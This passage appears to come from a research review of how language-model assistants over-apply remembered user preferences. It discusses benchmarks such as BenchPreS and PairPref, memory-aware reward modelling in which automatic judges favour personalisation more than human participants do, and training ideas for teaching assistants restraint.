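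The fine-tuning on PrefEval used q = 0. None of the four benchmark studies in this section trained a model, so they don't directly show that such training causes over-application. BenchPreS gives some indirect evidence. With the ordinary prompt, the reasoning versions of two models were better at following instructions in general than the versions without reasoning, but they applied both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often. Yoon and colleagues suspect that current training encourages models to follow preferences and gives them too few examples of when not to.

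The judge that supplies the reward can add to the problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one answer used their own memories and the other didn't. When the researchers told the models to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7 per cent of the time and the other answer 41.9 per cent. When the prompt encouraged as much personalisation as possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. Automatic judges chose the personalised answers considerably more often than the participants did, so a developer who used such a judge to train an assistant could end up with more personalisation than users want.

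With the ordinary prompt, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's personalised answers to its unpersonalised ones by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's unpersonalised answers by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers selected questions for which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

They then used the participants' choices to train a reward model that accounts for memory. It compares two answers on features such as the relevance of the memories and whether the answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and it learns a weight for each feature. On clear preferences from people who weren't in its training data, it predicted the choice 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language model acting as judge. This may be close to the limit, because when ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three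 days later, they chose the same side in only 74 per cent of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference.

A reward can also penalise forced personalisation directly. The scoring guide in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an answer −1 if it leaves out personal information it should have used, −2 if it forces in something unrelated, and as low as −5 if it piles up irrelevant details. But the coffee drinker's preference is relevant to his question even when he can't afford to follow it. In PairPref, a model judged the preference relevant in both situations for 98.6 per cent of pairs, so a penalty for irrelevance would miss most cases where a model applies a preference it shouldn't.

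To teach a model when a preference should not apply, training examples would have to show the same preference and request in situations that call for different answers. Yoon and colleagues suggest including reasoning in which the model lists the user's preferences, checks each against the occasion and rejects the unsuitable ones before writing, a pattern they saw when models succeeded on BenchPreS. More reasoning may not be enough by itself, because Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models also misjudged which preferences to apply. There seem to be no published results for an assistant trained on such contrasting situations and then tested on new ones.

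Judging whether a model shows restraint also sometimes requires looking at more than one answer. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether an assistant stops returning to a preference it has already used several times. A user who loves hiking may welcome one mention of it but not a fifth in the same week, even if each answer looks fine by itself. To teach a model this kind of restraint, a developer would have to reward it for its behavior across a whole series of conversations.
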